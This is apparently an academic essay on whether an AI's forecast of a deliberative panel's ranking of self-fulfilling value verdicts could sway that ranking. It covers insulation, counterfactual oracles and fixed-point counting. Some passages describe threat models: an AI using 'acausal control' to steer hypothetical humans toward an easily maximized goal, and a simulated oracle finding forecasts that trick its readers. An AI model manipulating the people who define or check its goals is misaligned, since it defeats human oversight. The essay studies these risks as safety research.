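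Divergent selves may still agree on some things. If every process a person could reasonably trust leads her to reject cruelty, the processes' disagreement about art doesn't make cruelty any more acceptable. Similarly, if the three councils had a fourth candidate, such as destroying all the resources, they might all rank it last while disagreeing about Low, Middle and High. The ranking stage would then have ruled out something terrible without finding a winner.

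### How much should each branch count?

Giving each council one vote is itself a choice of weights, so parts of the range with more candidates get more votes. Unequal weights need a justification, and in the first set of rankings they alone can determine the result.

Suppose the councils' weights add up to 1 and a majority means more than half the total. If each council favours its own verdict as in the first table, a candidate beats both others only if its own council has more than half the weight. The circle therefore remains with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Low wins outright with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but only because the Low council can outvote the other two together.

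A points system is even more sensitive. If a council's first choice receives two points and its second choice one, multiplied by the council's weight, equal weights give all three candidates exactly 1 point. Small changes then decide the winner:

| Weights (Low, Middle, High councils) | Low's points | Middle's points | High's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
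| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

In each row, the verdict preferred by the council with the extra tenth of the weight wins. With the second set of rankings, Middle wins under any weights, so nobody has to defend a particular choice of weights. The weights matter only when the councils disagree, and then each council has a reason to dispute them.

The councils could be weighted by the size of their basins, but that size reflects how the predictor's gradual search behaves, not how well a council reasons. Half the starting points for the search lead to Low and half to High, so those councils would each get a weight of 0.5 and the Middle council would get 0. With the first set of rankings, Low would then win with 1.5 points to High's 1 and Middle's 0.5. Weighting the branches by how likely the predictor is to forecast them would also fail to reflect how well the councils reason, and it would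 let the predictor influence the result.

Newberry and Ord (2021) suggest another approach for someone unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, and does what the parliament would decide. Their preferred version uses proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If each council had the same number of delegates and they all voted for their own council's verdict, Low, Middle and High would each have one chance in three, so the parliament would break the circle only by drawing lots.

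Deciding where the numbers come from is harder. A person who is unsure about ethics can use her own confidence in each theory. The branches share no such person, unless the original people decide how likely each council is to be right. They might trust the councils whose values stayed closest to their own, much as someone might give more weight to a future self who resembles her. This would reduce the influence of councils whose values had changed for the worse, but also of councils that had changed their minds for good reasons.

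Counting how strongly the councils feel could break the tie without giving them unequal weights, but we would need a way to compare their feelings. Pettigrew discusses several ways to compare the utilities of different selves, including a Zero-One Rule that gives each self's best option 1 and its worst 0. Suppose the Low council gives Middle 0.9, because it thinks Middle is almost as good as Low, while the other two councils give their second choices 0.5. With the first set of rankings, Middle then wins with 1.9 against 1.5 for each of the others. But the rule treats the councils as having equally much at stake. If the Low council cared only a tenth as much about the whole question, its scores would shrink to 0.1 for Low, 0.09 for Middle and 0 for High. High would then win with 1.5, ahead of Middle with 1.09 and Low with 0.6.

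The rankings can't show which of these scales is right, because two Low councils with the same order of preference might differ greatly in how strongly they hold it. Each council would also gain from a scale that made its own preferences look stronger. The designers could let the councils vote on the scale or the weights, but they would first have to decide how much each of those votes should count.

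## Does a forecast of the ranking change the ranking?

The three councils ranked the candidates without hearing any forecast of how they would rank them. But an AI that has to act on the ranking must also predict it. If the rankers hear this forecast or work it out, it may influence them as the earlier forecast influenced the council, in which case the choice among self-fulfilling verdicts would itself be partly self-fulfilling.

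### The selection map

The *selection map* describes this influence. It takes each candidate that the predictor might expect to win to the candidate that the rankers then put first. A ranking is *forecast-sensitive* if the winner changes with the forecast. With Low, Middle and High as candidates, there are 27 possible maps, because each of the three forecasts can lead to any of three winners. Only three of these maps give the same winner for every forecast, but this doesn't make sensitivity likely, because a panel with firm views has one of those three.

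A hypothetical panel shows how sensitive members must be to a forecast for it to change the result. With no forecast, 45 percent of members put High first, 35 percent put Middle first and 20 percent put Low first. The candidate with the most first places wins. Suppose that the same share of each camp abandons its own view and votes for whichever candidate it hears will win.

| Members who follow the forecast | Winner if they hear Low | Winner if they hear Middle | Winner if they hear High |
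|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | High | High | High |
| 10 percent | High | Middle | High |
| 25 percent | Low | Middle | High |

Each row is a selection map. When 10 percent of members follow the forecast, a forecast of Middle gives Middle 41.5 percent of the votes and High 40.5 percent. In general, if a candidate trails the leader by a fraction *d* of the votes without a forecast, a forecast of that candidate puts it first once the share of followers exceeds *d*/(1 + *d*). This threshold is about 9 percent for Middle and 20 percent for Low. If every member preferred Middle, as in the unanimous councils, a forecast could put another candidate first only if more than half of the members followed it.

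Drawing up a selection map requires imagining that the forecast is set by hand while everything else stays the same. Observing which forecasts and winners go together isn't enough, because even a panel that hears nothing would then look forecast-sensitive. Suppose a panel never hears the forecast, the designers think it is equally likely to favour Low or High, and their predictor is right nine times out of ten. If the designers learn that the predictor forecast Low, they should be 90 percent confident that Low will win. If an engineer instead overrides the predictor and types in Low, the chance stays at one half. Heitzig draws this distinction for an oracle that regards its own answers as effects of its parameters, and treats the answer as an intervention rather than as evidence.

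### How the forecast can reach the rankers

A forecast can change the ranking most directly if someone announces it to the panel. The designers might want this so that the panel can object if the AI has misunderstood the panel's reasoning. But then the panel responds to the announcement as well as to the candidates, and the AI has to predict how people who know its forecast will rank those candidates.

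The list of candidates can also reveal the forecast. A predictor that draws up the list might put the expected winner first, or describe it in more detail because it investigated that candidate most thoroughly. Rankers who understand how the predictor works could then infer the forecast. The designers can correct for the order because the process is hypothetical and can include as many panels as they like. Three candidates can appear in six orders, so six copies of the panel could each see a different one, and any advantage of coming first would average out. Differences between the descriptions are harder to remove.

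Rankers could also discover the forecast by studying the AI that makes it. They may be better at this than the AI is at studying them, because it can only estimate what they will conclude, while rankers who know its program and what it has observed can use the resources of Christiano's hypothetical environment to run it and read off the forecast. The AI would then be forecasting people who know its exact forecast without having been sent it.

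Readers of Christiano's proposal argued about this possibility online in 2012. One noted that the hypothetical human might output only the definition of a number, and worried that the AI could use "acausal control" to obtain a definition that was easy to maximize. The AI would not need to send the human a signal, because if the human works out how the AI will behave, the AI's dispositions can affect what the human decides. On further thought, the commenter considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever the human had to output.

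The reply was that the AI can't control a program that takes no input from it. Researchers who keep an AI in a box try to stop it from getting out, while the hypothetical humans here have to stop it from getting in. The initial program should take no input at all, and its inhabitants should not run the outer AI or any other unsafe AI. The AI would still control the number it is trying to raise, as it should, but not the people who define that number.

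One reply was that capable people might not respect that boundary. They might come to see it as a safety rule for beginners, and drop it once they understood enough theory to do without it. They could then simulate part of the outer AI, or reason about what it would do under various definitions, before choosing one. They might not need a copy of its program, since with enough resources they could consider every program that might be running outside and give more weight to the simpler ones.

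The reply is right about the input, but the rejoinder is also right that withholding the forecast from the rankers doesn't settle the matter. If they can compute the forecast, their ranking can depend on it just as if they had heard it. They also have good reason to model the AI, because they can't responsibly compare Low with High without knowing what the AI would do with each.

Even a ranker who has heard no forecast and simulated nothing can infer a forecast from her own thoughts. If she notices herself leaning towards High, she may conclude that a good predictor will have forecast High. The predictor can't steer her this way, because she never learns its actual forecast. But if she treats the supposed forecast as further support for High, she counts her own inclination twice, which gives an advantage to whatever happened to impress her first.

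### When does sensitivity undermine the ranking?

Some effects of a forecast are harmless. Suppose the AI must start preparing before it finishes working out what the panel would say. If it expects High, it may build large, durable stores for later generations, which make High easier to carry out and Low more wasteful. If the panel learns of the forecast and moves High up its ranking for this reason, it is weighing the consequences of each candidate. That is the panel's task, so forbidding it would be odd.

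By contrast, a member who favours High because she expects it to win only repeats the predictor's guess, when the designers consulted the panel to learn which candidate is best. We can distinguish the two kinds of member by holding the consequences of each candidate fixed and changing only which one the panel expects to win. Members who care about the stores keep their ranking, because the stores are there whatever anyone expects, while those who follow the forecast change theirs.

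It is less clear whether a member should take the forecast as evidence about the arguments. She might reason that the predictor has studied the case for High and expects it to persuade her, so the case is probably good. This is sensible if the predictor worked out what she would conclude if she didn't hear the forecast. But if a forecast of either Low or High would have come true, the forecast is as poor a guide for her as it was for the original council.

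Members may also change their votes without changing their opinions. In the invented panel, suppose Low's supporters prefer Middle to High. If they hear that High will win, they can all vote for Middle, which then beats High by 55 percent to 45. If they hear that Middle will win, they may feel free to vote for Low again, and High wins with 45 percent. Both forecasts fail because of the counting rule, and changing the rule may be enough to fix this. If High's supporters also prefer Middle to Low, comparing the candidates in pairs gives Middle a majority over each of the others without tactical voting.

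### What happens when people know about a forecast

Election experiments are the closest parallel to telling a panel which candidate is ahead. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*, votes for the most popular option rose by 7 percent on average when participants saw polls. The additional votes came from both minority and moderately popular options. An effect of this size could settle a close contest but would rarely overturn a clear majority.

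Misleading polls can also change who wins. In *Can Biased Polls Distort Electoral Results?*, Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues (2022) ran laboratory elections with 375 participants. In some elections, voters saw only the polls in which a particular candidate had the largest share of the vote, and that candidate won more often than in elections with unbiased polls. The effect persisted after eighteen rounds, even though repeated play gave voters the chance to learn about the bias.

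People who hear a forecast of their own choice respond less uniformly. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, asked 754 people to divide 200 points between themselves and a stranger. An AI trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used each participant's age, education and other personal details to predict whether they would give the stranger at most a quarter of the points, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. It was about 62 percent accurate in tests. Only some participants saw their prediction before deciding.

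Seeing the prediction did not significantly affect whether people chose an amount outside the predicted range, though within the range they tended to give somewhat less. Participants who scored high on reactance, a tendency to resist perceived threats to one's freedom, did depart significantly from the prediction, by giving less. Gorny and colleagues explain such reactions with a model in which a person likes to believe that she has free will, and acting differently from a forecast strengthens that belief. A forecast of exactly what she would otherwise have done can therefore lead her to do something else.

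A few members like this could change a close ranking. If more than a ninth of High's supporters in the invented panel switched to Middle on hearing a forecast that High would win, Middle would overtake High. High would then win only if the panel did not hear the forecast.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) studied people who knew that an AI had predicted their choice but not what it had predicted. Participants played a version of Newcomb's problem with two boxes. The first always contained a dollar. The second contained three dollars if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed when participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking only the second.

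In a first study with 200 participants, 41 percent gave up the sure dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel had filled the box. In a second study with 601 participants, 42 to 45 percent gave it up with the AI and about 15 percent without it. Across both studies, the supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. No algorithm was predicting anything, so the effect came entirely from what participants believed.

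Some participants who took one box may have had a sensible reason. Someone who treats her own choice as evidence of the prediction expects more money from one box if she thinks the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. Participants put its accuracy at about 62 percent on average, slightly below that threshold, and the estimates of those who took one box did not differ significantly from those of participants who took both. Some individuals may have given estimates above two thirds, but others may have given the prediction more weight than their own estimates justified.

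Experience did not remove the effect. In a further study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each what the AI had supposedly predicted. For one group, it always predicted that they would take both boxes. The share of that group taking only one box fell over the rounds but was still 31 percent in the last, twice the share in the earlier random condition. Across both groups, the fixed predictions were correct 51 percent of the time at the start and 59 percent at the end, because the participants changed their behaviour.

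It is uncertain how far these findings apply to idealized deliberators. The participants made quick decisions for small sums, whereas the deliberators could spend centuries discussing how a forecast was affecting them. The deliberators would also know that several forecasts of the original verdict could have come true, which nobody explained to the people in these studies. But Naito and Shirado found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar, which counts against the idea that better understanding alone would make the effect disappear. Their participants also had a financial reason to care what the AI had predicted, which rankers would lack unless the forecast changed what the AI did.

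The designers would be emulating people like the participants in these experiments, so they can't safely assume that rankers will ignore a forecast. But the experiments don't determine the selection map, because some participants moved towards a forecast and others moved away from it, and a panel could contain both kinds of people in unknown proportions.

### Keeping the forecast from the rankers

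*Insulation* is any measure that keeps forecasts, and reasoning about the predictor, from affecting the deliberators. Someone may leak information in a real election or clinical trial, but a hypothetical panel has only the inputs that its definition provides. If the designers leave the forecast out, nobody can add it later.

The ranking stage needs a list of candidates as input, but the list doesn't have to come from the AI. The designers can define it as all the fixed points of the reaction map, arranged from smallest to largest. If the hypothetical environment has enough computing power, it can run the original council under every forecast on a fine grid and give the panel the results. The predictor then has no part in choosing or describing the candidates.

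Limits on modelling the predictor have to be more selective. The panel needs to know what an AI would do if it pursued High, but not which candidate the AI expects the panel to choose. The panel can learn the first without the second by simulating an imaginary AI that was given High directly as its goal. Such an AI has no reason to forecast the panel's ranking, so the simulation shows the consequences of High without revealing a forecast. The panel can do the same for Low and Middle.

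This limit is hard to enforce. Giving the panel less time or computing power would weaken the reason for trusting its members, which is that they can reflect at length with great resources. The designers could ask members to promise not to study the real predictor, but that would rely on them keeping a rule whose purpose they may come to doubt. Hiding the predictor's existence would go further, but members who found themselves in a strange environment, comparing three complete plans for the world's resources, might well guess what their answer was for.

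How openly the designers withhold a forecast also matters. Gorny and colleagues included a group in which an earlier participant with experience of AI tools decided whether people would see a prediction. Giving fell most among people who learned that this person had decided not to show them one. They also read that the person had not found the tool helpful, so the decision itself may not explain the drop. Still, a panel that knows someone is withholding a forecast is in a different position from one that has never thought about forecasts.

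### A forecast that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle, a design by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, addresses self-fulfilling forecasts by changing how the predictor is scored. A device has a small chance of erasing the oracle's answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle is scored only when this happens. It therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, and gains nothing from an answer that makes itself true.

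Armstrong tested the idea in a simulation in which the average outcome depended on the published forecast. The forecasts −2 and 4 were self-consistent on average. A narrow range near 2.5 represented tricking the readers and gave the oracle perfect accuracy. An oracle that ignored its own influence settled on 4 in about 69 percent of runs and got stuck at the lowest permitted forecast in the rest. One that accounted for its influence and could choose among 101 answers found the range near 2.5 and kept forecasting within it. For the counterfactual oracle, the simulation erased the answer in a tenth of the rounds and replaced it with 0. This oracle settled on 1, the average outcome when the published forecast was 0.

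But the answer 1 was not self-consistent, because the average outcome would have been 2 if people had read it. Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions in general for this reason. They assume that the person asking never learns the answer, which is false once she has read it. If the outcome depends on what she believes, the answer describes a situation she isn't in. Heitzig therefore prefers an answer that still holds after people have read it, even if it has to be a set of values.

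The objection is convincing for a founder who asks about her own company and then acts on the answer, but it doesn't apply to a panel that never learns the forecast. The AI reads the forecast and the panel does the ranking, so the forecast can correctly assume that the panel hasn't heard it. Even people alive today could read that the panel will choose High without making the forecast false, provided the designers had already fixed the panel's memories and surroundings. In the invented panel, the unread forecast is High in every row of the table, because followers have no forecast to follow.

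Armstrong's training method is harder to apply here because, like Perdomo's, it needs observed outcomes, and a hypothetical panel produces none. The designers can still use Armstrong's question and define the winner as the candidate the panel ranks first when it hears no forecast.

The objection returns if the rankers work out the forecast for themselves. Suppose they simulate an AI predicting what they would do in ignorance, and find that it predicts they would choose High. They are no longer ignorant, and if learning this makes them choose Middle, the forecast no longer matches their choice. A counterfactual forecast therefore depends on the limits on modelling and can't replace them.

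If these measures work for the ranking stage, the designers have to explain why they didn't use them earlier. An insulated council would reach a single verdict, so there would be no candidates to rank. A separate ranking makes sense only if the first deliberation is harder to insulate. It might be, because the first council has to write a goal from scratch and may need to examine how the real AI would interpret each draft. The panel only compares finished verdicts and can study an imaginary AI instead. But if the panel can't tell what High would lead to without examining the real AI, it will come across the forecast as the council did.

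## Is ranking more likely than the first deliberation to give a single answer?

If the designers can't fully insulate the panel, its ranking may have the same defect as the council's verdict. A candidate is a *self-consistent selection* if the rankers put it first when they hear that it will win, which makes it a fixed point of the selection map. The ranking settles the choice without further help only if there is exactly one. Three possible panels show what else can happen:

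| Panel | Winner if it hears Low | Winner if it hears Middle | Winner if it hears High | Self-consistent selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | High | High | High | High |
| Deferential | Low | Middle | High | All three |
| Restless | High | Low | Middle | None |

The firm panel gives a single answer, as the designers hoped. The deferential panel returns the same list it received. The restless panel leaves the AI worse off than the original council did, because no forecast of its choice can be correct. A panel could behave this way if its majority preferences formed a cycle, as the branch councils' did when each favoured its own verdict. Whichever candidate the panel expects to win, a majority prefers another and can unite behind it.

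### Drawing the responses at random

Counting the possible maps gives a rough standard of comparison. Berghammer, Desharnais and Winter (2025), in *Counting Specific Classes of Relations Regarding Fixed Points and Reflexive Points*, work out how many functions on a finite set have a given number of fixed points. With *n* candidates, the number of selection maps with exactly *k* self-consistent selections is

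C(*n*, *k*) × (*n* − 1)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* candidates out of *n*. The forecasts of those *k* candidates come true, and each of the other forecasts can lead to any of the *n* − 1 candidates it doesn't name. For three candidates, 8 maps have no self-consistent selection, 12 have one, 6 have two and 1 has three.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the panel's response to each forecast is an independent random draw in which every candidate is equally likely. All 27 maps are then equally likely. The chance of exactly one self-consistent selection is 12/27, or 44 percent, while the chance of none is 8/27 and the chance of several is 7/27. For *n* candidates, the chance of exactly one is

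*n* × (1/*n*) × (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹,

because any of the *n* forecasts can be the one that comes true, with a chance of 1/*n*, and the other *n* − 1 must all fail. This is 39 percent for ten candidates and approaches 1/*e*, about 37 percent, as the list grows. The length of the list soon stops mattering much. Berghammer and colleagues found that 65.1 percent of functions on ten elements have at least one fixed point, compared with 63.3 percent on 250.

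The panel's attitude to forecasts matters far more. Suppose the rankers toss a coin for each forecast. On heads they defer and put the forecast candidate first, and on tails they draw at random as before. A forecast then comes true with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. The chance of exactly one self-consistent selection falls to 3 × 2/3 × (1/3)² = 2/9, and the chance of several rises to 20/27. The table adds two other ways in which a panel might respond on heads:

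| Response to a forecast | None | Exactly one | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a random draw | 30% | 44% | 26% |
| On heads, accept the forecast candidate | 4% | 22% | 74% |
| On heads, choose one of the other candidates | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| On heads, choose a favourite picked in advance | 23% | 56% | 21% |

Deference and defiance both make a single answer less likely. If each of the three forecasts has the same independent chance *q* of coming true, the probability that exactly one does is 3*q*(1 − *q*)². This is highest when *q* is 1/3, the value random draws already give. A favourite makes a single answer more likely because it leads the panel to respond to different forecasts in the same way. If the panel keeps to its favourite nine times in ten, the chance of a single answer rises to 88 percent.

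### What the random draws leave out

These percentages are not estimates for any real panel. The same people respond to every forecast, often for the same reasons, so their responses would not be independent. They would also have opinions about the candidates, which the assumption of equal chances does not account for.

The candidates may also have a natural order, as Low, Middle and High do. Suppose a higher forecast never leads the panel to a lower choice. Only 10 of the 27 maps meet this condition, and all ten have at least one self-consistent selection. A predictor that starts with Low and keeps replacing its forecast with the panel's response can never move down the list, so it must eventually reach a self-consistent selection. This rules out the restless panel, but five of the ten maps have more than one self-consistent selection. If the ten are equally likely, the chance of more than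 one is 50 percent, almost twice the chance with independent draws.

Game theorists have found a similar effect. A *pure Nash equilibrium* is a set of definite choices, one for each player, in which nobody would gain by changing only her own. Each choice is a best response to the others, much as a self-consistent selection is the panel's response to its own forecast. *The number of pure Nash equilibria in a random game* (Takahashi, 2008) examines two-player games in which a higher choice by one player never makes a lower choice best for the other. As these games grow, they have many more equilibria on average than random games in general. Similarly, with ten ordered candidates, a selection map has about 2.8 self-consistent selections on average if every map that respects the order is equally likely, and exactly 1 if every map of any kind is.

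Shared interests also multiply equilibria. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, give the second player the same payoff as the first with probability *p*, and otherwise draw her payoff separately. If each player has *K* options, the expected number of equilibria is

*pK*²/(2*K* − 1) + 1 − *p*.

When *p* is one half, this is 1.4 for three options and about 26 for a hundred. Mimun and colleagues also report an earlier finding by Rinott and Scarsini that the number falls towards zero in large games if the players' payoffs tend to oppose each other. Rankers resemble players with a shared interest if they like to agree with an accurate predictor, and opponents if they like to prove it wrong.

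Indifference can also produce multiple answers. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019) studies games with many players, two options each and random payoffs that may tie. According to Mimun and colleagues, any positive chance of a tie makes the number of equilibria grow without limit as more players join. Similarly, rankers who are indifferent between two candidates can go along with a forecast of either.

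### When no forecast comes true

The restless panel has a counterpart in research on *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that affect what they predict. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. The outcome jumps from above the forecast to below it, so no forecast matches its outcome. Such jumps are common where people act on a cutoff. Schools, for example, often use a cutoff in the predicted probability of graduation to decide which students to help, and researchers found a jump in students' chances of graduating at such a cutoff in Wisconsin's public schools. A vote also has a cutoff, since one extra ballot can change the winner.

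The predictor can sometimes avoid the jump by announcing a probability for each candidate. The rankers then choose by a lottery whose odds may depend on the announcement. If small changes in the announced probabilities lead only to small changes in the rankers' odds, Brouwer's theorem again guarantees a self-consistent forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, make this point about probability forecasts in general.

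For instance, the restless panel might draw one candidate from the announced lottery and respond as if it had heard a forecast of that candidate. High then wins with the probability announced for Low, Low with the probability announced for Middle, and Middle with the probability announced for High. The announced odds match the panel's odds only if each candidate's probability is one third.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use the same idea for computer programs that predict one another. One of their programs queries an oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite. A definite yes or a definite no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time and no half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle's rules allow either answer.

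Requiring small changes in the forecast to produce only small changes in the response rules out some panels. Suppose the restless panel instead finds the most likely winner in the forecast and unanimously chooses the candidate that beats it. Its choice then jumps whenever two candidates swap places at the top. Announcing equal odds doesn't help if the panel breaks ties by a fixed rule, because it still chooses one candidate for certain. It does help if a tie lets the panel use any lottery, including the announced one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) relies on this sort of freedom to prove that reflective oracles exist, using a theorem of Kakutani that allows a set of acceptable responses to each forecast instead of a single response.

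Another remedy is to choose a definite forecast at random. Farina and Perdomo show that, however abruptly people respond, this can always produce a kind of stability in which no single forecast would have had a smaller average error on the outcomes that the random forecasts caused. In the example with the cutoff at one half, a forecaster could announce 0.5 and 0.501 equally often. The outcomes would be 1 and 0 equally often, and no fixed forecast would fit them noticeably better, but every forecast would miss by about one half. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the same remedy for systems that learn by trial and error. Random choice would be little use to an AI that has to know which candidate the panel ranked first.

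The AI would also have to turn a self-consistent lottery into a goal. It could draw one candidate and pursue it, or use the odds as weights and pursue a mixture of all three. With the restless panel, drawing one candidate means a one in three chance that later generations get nothing. The odds reflect only how the rankers respond to forecasts, not whether they find that risk acceptable. If they thought Low was a catastrophe but responded in the same way, its chance would still be one in three. Members might sincerely think that drawing lots is fairest, but then the lottery should have been one of the candidates they ranked.

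Lotteries don't guarantee a single answer either. If the deferential panel adopts whatever odds it hears, every lottery is self-consistent, so there are infinitely many possible selections instead of three. In a milder example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, depositors read the forecast, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent forecasts.

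### How much insulation gives a single answer?

A map has only one fixed point if it is a *contraction*, which means that it brings any two forecasts closer together by at least some fixed proportion. In symbols, there is a number *L* below 1 such that

|*g*(*s*) − *g*(*t*)| ≤ *L* |*s* − *t*| for all forecasts *s* and *t*.

For a smooth reaction map, this means the slope stays between −*L* and *L*, so the earlier argument about slopes rules out a second fixed point. By a theorem of Banach, a fixed point always exists, and repeated correction leads to it from any starting point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives a machine-learning version, in which repeatedly retraining a model on the data it influences leads to a unique stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

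Partial insulation can turn a reaction map into a contraction. If *c* is the council's verdict without a forecast and *λ* is the weight it still gives the forecast, it reacts with

(1 − *λ*)*c* + *λg*(*s*).

The invented council's steepest slope is now 1.5*λ*, so there is a single self-consistent verdict for any *λ* below 2/3, as before. The limit is about 0.75 for Heitzig's startup and about 0.80 for the bank run.

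These limits hold regardless of what the council would decide without a forecast, so they are sometimes stricter than necessary. Three self-consistent verdicts appear as soon as *λ* exceeds 2/3 if *c* is 0.5, but only when *λ* exceeds about 0.83 if *c* is 0.3.

The forecast can change a verdict considerably even when only one verdict is self-consistent. A council that would set aside 0.3 for later generations without a forecast sets aside about 0.27 if *λ* is 0.25 and 0.14 if it is 0.65. At 0.65, the forecast has cut the share by more than half. Each of these verdicts is the only self-consistent one for its weight, so designers who checked only that there was a single answer would miss this effect.

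The predictor may not report the single answer either. Oesterheld and colleagues show that standard scoring rules can favour a dishonest forecast even when the reaction map is a contraction. They simulated 948 random linear responses to forecasts about five outcomes, and the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.15 away from the self-consistent one. For comparison, two forecasts that are each certain of a different outcome are about 1.41 apart.

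### The parity objection

The *parity objection* is that insulation strong enough to leave the panel with one self-consistent selection would probably have left the council with one verdict and nothing to rank. If the designers can't insulate the council, it is unclear why they could insulate a panel of the same people. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that people could limit their use of a predictor that reports fixed points to situations with a unique desirable fixed point. Designers who could arrange such a situation for the council would not need a ranking.

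The invented cases strengthen the objection, because they suggest that more members must ignore the forecast for a ranking to give a single answer than for a numerical verdict to do so. Suppose *λ* is the share of council members who react to the forecast with *g*, while the others keep to 0.3, and the council adopts the average of their views. If *λ* is a quarter, there is one self-consistent verdict, at about 0.27. But if a quarter of the members follow the forecast on the panel that splits 45, 35 and 20 percent between High, Middle and Low, all three candidates are self-consistent selections. The results differ because a few members who follow the forecast can change which candidate wins a vote, even though they would change an average only a little.

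The council has several verdicts to rank only if more than 83 percent of its members react to the forecast. In these examples, ranking is therefore needed and gives a single answer only if more than 83 percent of the council reacts but less than about 9 percent of the panel does, or less than half if the panel is unanimous. This comparison assumes that the council averages its members' views. If it voted for one of several policies instead, it would be as fragile as the panel.

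### Is a short comparison easier to insulate?

A supporter of ranking could reply that such a fall is plausible because the panel has a smaller task. Members who spend a week comparing three finished verdicts and studying an imaginary AI have fewer occasions to think about the real predictor than a council that spends centuries on a theory of value.

It is also easier to find out whether the ranking has a single answer. With three candidates, there are only three definite forecasts, and a predictor that can work out the panel's response to each can check them all. Searching for a self-consistent verdict among all possible verdicts may be much harder. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a stable model is "PPAD-hard" once predictions influence outcomes strongly enough, so no known method solves that problem efficiently in general. Checking the three forecasts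 shows how many self-consistent selections there are, but doesn't reduce them to one.

A smaller panel may also have less influence among its members to control. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies groups of learning systems whose predictions change the data on which the others train. A matrix records how far a change in one system can shift each of the others. The group is sure to have a single stable outcome if the matrix's spectral radius, roughly the factor by which influence grows as it passes around the group, is below 1.

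As a loose analogy, suppose each panel member changes her view by 0.2 for every unit by which each colleague changes hers. The factor is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for a panel of three and 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 for a panel of seven, so only the panel of three is sure to settle on a single outcome. The factor also depends on who influences whom. If the members sit in a ring and each listens only to the next, it is 0.2 for a panel of any size. The designers could therefore make a large council sure to settle on one outcome by limiting who confers with whom, and the parity objection would apply again.

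Members who have only a week also have less time to notice that a forecast has swayed them and to correct for it. The designers therefore need to explain why less reflection would be enough for a ranking that decides what the AI pursues.

### Reasons to expect more or less agreement

Rankers may agree despite a forecast if some candidates are clearly worse than others. A candidate is *dominated* if every member thinks some other candidate is better. Dominated candidates are likely when members wanted to cooperate but wouldn't cooperate alone, since they may all prefer High even if they reached Low. If Low and Middle are both dominated and members never choose dominated candidates, only High is left. Removing only Low helps much less. If the panel then chooses at random between Middle and High after each forecast, the chance of exactly one self-consistent selection is 50 percent, compared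 with 44 percent when it chooses at random among all three.

In games, an option is dominated if another is better whatever the other player does. Mimun and colleagues report that Alon and colleagues proved that repeatedly removing dominated options from large random two-player games almost never leaves a single outcome. The candidates here aren't random, but dominated ones could be rarer among them, because each has come through a long deliberation that should have exposed obvious mistakes.

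Members whose values conflict over later generations will probably disagree again when they rank the verdicts. The ranking may also divide the panel more evenly, so that fewer members need to follow a forecast to change the winner. If 34 percent of members prefer High, 33 percent prefer Middle and 33 percent prefer Low, a forecast that Low will win comes true once about 1 percent of members follow it, and the same is true of Middle.

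Designers also turn to a ranking only after the first deliberation has produced several self-consistent verdicts, which is evidence about how the deliberators respond. Suppose the designers think it equally likely that the deliberators respond at random or that they defer to the forecast half the time, as in the coin-toss example, and suppose the first deliberation chooses among three verdicts. Before it starts, the chance of a single answer is one third. But deliberators who defer produce several answers more often, so if the first deliberation produces several, the probability that they defer rises from 1/2 to 20/27. If the same deliberators then rank three candidates, with new responses but the same habits, the chance of a single answer is only about 28 percent. The ranking is much more promising if they followed the forecast only because they couldn't coordinate.

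## Does letting the deliberators choose start an endless regress?

The deferential panel puts first whichever candidate it hears will win, so its ranking rules out none of Low, Middle and High, and someone still has to choose among them. The designers could ask for a second ranking, but a forecast of that ranking may influence it too. If several candidates again come first when forecast to win, the designers need a third ranking to choose among them, and a forecast may influence that one as well.

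An endless series of questions isn't always a problem. Suppose a panel ranks High first whatever it hears. Someone can still ask whether a second panel would endorse this ranking, whether a third would endorse the second's, and so on forever, but the AI can act on the first ranking without waiting for the others. The deferential panel, however, leaves the choice to the next ranking every time. If no ranking ever settles the choice, the whole series gives the AI no reason to pursue one candidate over another.

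### Ranking the survivors again

Whether the regress ends depends on how the rankers respond to forecasts. If they ignore them, the regress ends at the first ranking because only one candidate survives. The regress never ends if the rankers always defer to the forecasts, because all three candidates survive every ranking.

A panel that responds at random falls between these extremes. Suppose that every forecast leads to a random winner, as in the earlier calculation for a single ranking, and that the panel draws new responses each time it ranks the survivors. The process stops when one candidate is left or no forecast comes true.

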